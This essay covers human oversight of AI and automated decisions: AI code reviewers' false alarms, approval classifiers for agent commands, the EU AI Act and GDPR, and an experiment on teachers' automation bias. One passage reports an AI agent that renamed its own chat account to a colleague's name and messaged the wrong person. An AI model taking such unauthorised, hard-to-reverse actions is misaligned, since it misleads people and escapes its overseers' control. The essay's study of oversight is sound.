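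AI reviewers can miss very few bugs on some tasks. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 current models reviewed small hardware designs, half of which had a bug. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 designs were faulty, a reviewer that caught 48 of them would also reject 19 correct designs at the low end of that range and about 560 at the high end. At the high end, only one rejection in 13 would be of a faulty design.

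Requiring several AI reviewers to agree would make this worse, because their false alarms add up, as they do with factory inspectors. If five independent reviewers each wrongly rejected 10% of correct changes, at least one would object to about 41% of those changes. Someone then has to settle the objections. More detailed instructions may not reduce the false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that elaborate prompts can make models more likely to criticise correct code.

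The case for replacing people is therefore strongest for repetitive approvals, where people performed poorly and the classifier rarely blocked harmless commands. For finished code, an AI reviewer is a useful addition, especially if it can run tests and is at least as capable as the model that wrote the code. It can't reliably check code against unwritten requirements, so review by someone who knows what the software is for is still useful.

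### Fewer approvals and reversible actions

An agent that asks less often leaves its user more time for each question. If 200 commands in a day include five that could do lasting damage, spending 15 seconds on each command takes 50 minutes. Spending two minutes on each of the five takes ten minutes, and the user no longer has to search for them among 195 harmless ones. This relies on software to pick out the five, so, as with factory cameras, people would also need to check a random sample of the commands it let through. A company could add harmless fake prompts like those in Anthropic's study to find out how many dangerous commands its own staff catch.

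Making mistakes easy to undo is another way to reduce the number of approvals. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check by the classifier, because programmers can restore earlier versions. This works well for code that nobody has used yet.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much undoing could have helped in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of which were answering research questions rather than writing software. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have repeated after a restart. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and showed up much later. An AI model classified the failures, so the exact counts are uncertain.

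In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents usually did nothing about it. A separate reviewer reading the record might have stopped many of those runs early, when there was less to undo. But some effects can't be reversed. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent looking for a colleague in a company's chat system renamed its own account to the colleague's name and sent its question to the wrong person. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back or unsent the message. Actions like these, which reach other people or outside systems, need approval beforehand.

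## Laws that require a person to oversee automated decisions

Companies mostly decide for themselves which of an AI agent's actions need a person's approval. They have less freedom to automate some decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. In the European Union, two laws limit fully automated decisions. The AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI products, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs the use of personal data.

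### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal cases, as well as AI safety components in certain products. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
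- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in the legislative history to explain why. They also criticise the Act for explicitly making only the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training.

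Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only add a notice telling overseers that automation bias exists. Such a notice would probably achieve little, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that even training and explicit instructions do not prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the Act calls for *effective* oversight, it requires measures that actually reduce the bias. But a regulator would find a breach hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong decision is not proof that automation bias caused it. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine time stamps for signs that an overseer had approved decisions too quickly.

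Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that a log of both confirmations could be enough. Neither the article nor the preamble clearly prevents the second person from seeing the first person's answer.

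Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and an officer working alone would confirm 30 of them. Two officers judging independently would both confirm 9. If their judgments had "high" dependence, they would both confirm about 20, according to the nuclear industry's formula. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if that law considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest.

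### Dates and exemptions

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

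One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, so the standards will largely determine what Article 14 means in practice. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

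The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but they let the European Commission limit how Article 14 applies to certain products if other safety law protects people at least as well. They also specify that the general duty to support employees' understanding of AI does not oblige a company to "guarantee any specific level" of it. Article 14 does not apply directly to AI in cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

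### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

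Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having a person make the final decision. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information. Britain's regulator added in 2020 that the rule still applies if somebody merely rubber-stamps the decision.

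In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used when deciding whether to grant loans. The court held that Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to the score itself if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even though the lender's staff can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR.

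Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Regulators treat very frequent agreement with the machine as a warning sign. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, cites an audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

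As with the high approval rate for AI agents' commands, that figure alone does not show that reviewers were careless, since the system may usually have been right. But the oversight could also have been almost useless. If the system were right only 80% of the time, reviewers who overruled 5% of cases at random would still agree with it 95% of the time but catch only one error in 20. Pressing reviewers to disagree more often would help only if they could tell which recommendations were wrong.

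### Green's critique

Many governments have assumed that people can catch the errors of automated systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 relied on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining "meaningful" precisely.

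Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that policies requiring human oversight depend on abilities people have not been shown to have. Officials already make the final decision in many controversial cases, so a ban on fully automated decisions changes little. Officials also do not always use their discretion well. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

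It is hard to establish how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, though that doesn't excuse the racial disparity. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people improve on an AI when they are better than it at the task. Together, these findings suggest that Green's conclusion is too general. Oversight works in some jobs, though he is right that lawmakers cannot assume it will.

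Green also argues that ineffective oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it cannot change the sentence, and that if it can, the judge's discretion does not resolve the court's own concerns about errors and bias.

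Oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The test driver in Tempe is a less clear case because she broke an explicit rule, though Uber's choices also contributed to the crash.

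### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

Green does not want to leave the decisions to algorithms. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and gives evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
2. It publishes this justification, and may use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

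If the evidence is insufficient, the agency cannot use the algorithm. The main advantage is that someone would have to test the overseers first, whereas under existing policies an agency can often satisfy the rule by appointing an overseer.

A written justification can be wrong too, as Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX was. An agency could repeat Boeing's mistake of unrealistic testing by asking officials to find a few obvious errors in a quiet room. Waiting for evidence also leads to avoidable mistakes if the officials who currently decide without an algorithm would make fewer with one. Green's test would be fairer if agencies also had to report how accurate their existing decisions are.

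### Reasons to keep an overseer who catches few errors

People also defend oversight for reasons that do not depend on how many errors it catches. One is that everyone deserves to have their own circumstances considered. Green cites the legal and computing scholar Reuben Binns, who argues that this takes human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. A Greek teacher in the experiment described below asked how to grade a child who would be "married off at 12" if held back a year, a question that a more accurate grading program would not answer.

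Another reason is that people need a way to contest a decision. The person affected may know something that neither the machine nor its overseer knows, like the mother who noticed that her child's prescription was too strong. Appeals also give the reviewer a better task. Appealed decisions are probably wrong more often than randomly chosen ones, so the prevalence effect should be weaker, and the reviewer has a specific complaint to investigate. But Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm, may be slow, and does little for people who don't know they can make one.

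A third reason is that someone should be accountable for a decision, but this is fair only if that person has real control over it. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian scheme called Robodebt automatically matched tax and welfare records and demanded money from people who often did not owe it. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many notices went out without proper review. Blaming the staff would not have changed those targets.

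Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act may reflect a preference for human autonomy. The Act warns only about excessive trust in machines, and so treats wrongly following an AI as worse than wrongly overruling one. But other people bear the consequences of the overseer's autonomy. An applicant wrongly refused a loan is no better off if the official overruled the AI than if the official followed it.

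These are good reasons to give people a hearing and to make a named official responsible, but they do not justify using a less accurate algorithm on the assumption that the official will correct its errors.

### Teachers correcting wrong grades

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested that assumption on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the proposed grade was too harsh and the fair grade was 8. For the others, only one was correct, so the proposed grade was too lenient and the fair grade was 2.

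The researchers also told the teachers, at random, that the proposed grade came from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own grades. The table shows how far, on average, these were from the fair grade. The proposed grade was 3 points off.

| Proposed grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
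| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh grades, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. That is the study's headline result:

0.30 / 1.38 ≈ 22%

The unadjusted difference in the table is smaller, at 0.20 points (14%). The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure is about 8% to 36%, so the label very probably had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

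For lenient grades, the adjusted difference was −0.11 points (interval −0.63 to 0.41), which was not statistically significant. However, the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, so the study does not rule out that the label makes a difference when an AI is too generous.

For lawmakers, the more important result may be that much of the error remained under either label. The teachers had the expertise to judge the work, the power to change the grade and a list of the correct answers, yet their grades retained about half of the original error in the harsh case and more in the lenient one. A warning that completely removed the effect of the AI label would have eliminated only about a fifth of the error remaining in the harsh AI-labelled grades (0.30 out of 1.58 points). Most of the problem was not specific to AI, as with the doctors who followed bad advice from any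 source.

The researchers suggest that teachers let harsh AI grades stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked teachers about these perceptions after the teachers had chosen a grade, and on average teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case. The effect also looked larger among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance.

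Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment cannot show what happens after hundreds of correct AI grades. No real student's grade was at stake. Teachers at work usually wouldn't have a list of correct answers, which would make errors harder to find, but they would know the student and might take more care.

### What official guidance recommends

The EDPS report is guidance on good practice and does not interpret the law. Drawing on work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the authority to change it, and intentions that fit the role, meaning that they try to prevent harm. The report also calls for enough time, decent working conditions, and training that includes examples of the system's failures.

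Formal authority to override automated decisions has little effect if managers discourage people from using it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the program, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

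Human oversight also depends on what the overseer wants to achieve. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, a problem that more time or a better override button would not have solved.

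For important decisions, the EDPS describes having two people judge a case at the same time without seeing each other's answers. This is stricter than the AI Act clearly requires for biometric matches, and closer to the independent checks that nurses rarely managed. Its report also recommends outside audits and, where there are too many decisions to review, checks on a representative sample. Sampling can show how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't help people whose cases were decided wrongly but not sampled.

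The report borrows a broader approach, "institutionalised distrust", from Johann Laux. It assumes that overseers, like machines, will sometimes be biased or wrong. Under this approach, organisations would rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, let those affected go to court, and publish test results showing how well the oversight works.

### Does anyone have to measure the catch rate?

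The AI Act requires providers to document how accurate a high-risk system is expected to be. But neither the AI Act nor the GDPR explicitly requires an organisation to test what share of the system's errors its overseers catch, and neither sets a limit on the share they may miss.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14, by using the word "effective", already obliges companies to check whether their safeguards against automation bias work. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will demand anything so expensive for every high-risk system. They suggest a cheaper option, in which the standards refer to the latest research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight performs. Most of the AI Act's standards are unfinished, so their drafters could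 still include such measures.

When decisions have a clear right answer, a test of overseers can be small. With 100 planted errors, an organisation could easily tell overseers who catch 80% from those who catch 50%. It would also have to count the correct decisions that overseers overrule.

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the program selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only

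0.30 / 0.40 = 75%

of the men's, which fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would look at the context as well as the numbers. With so few applicants, the difference could also easily be chance. An employer cannot calculate a catch rate for unfairness until somebody decides what counts as unfair, but it can still test whether its overseers notice a misread qualification or another applicant's record in the file.
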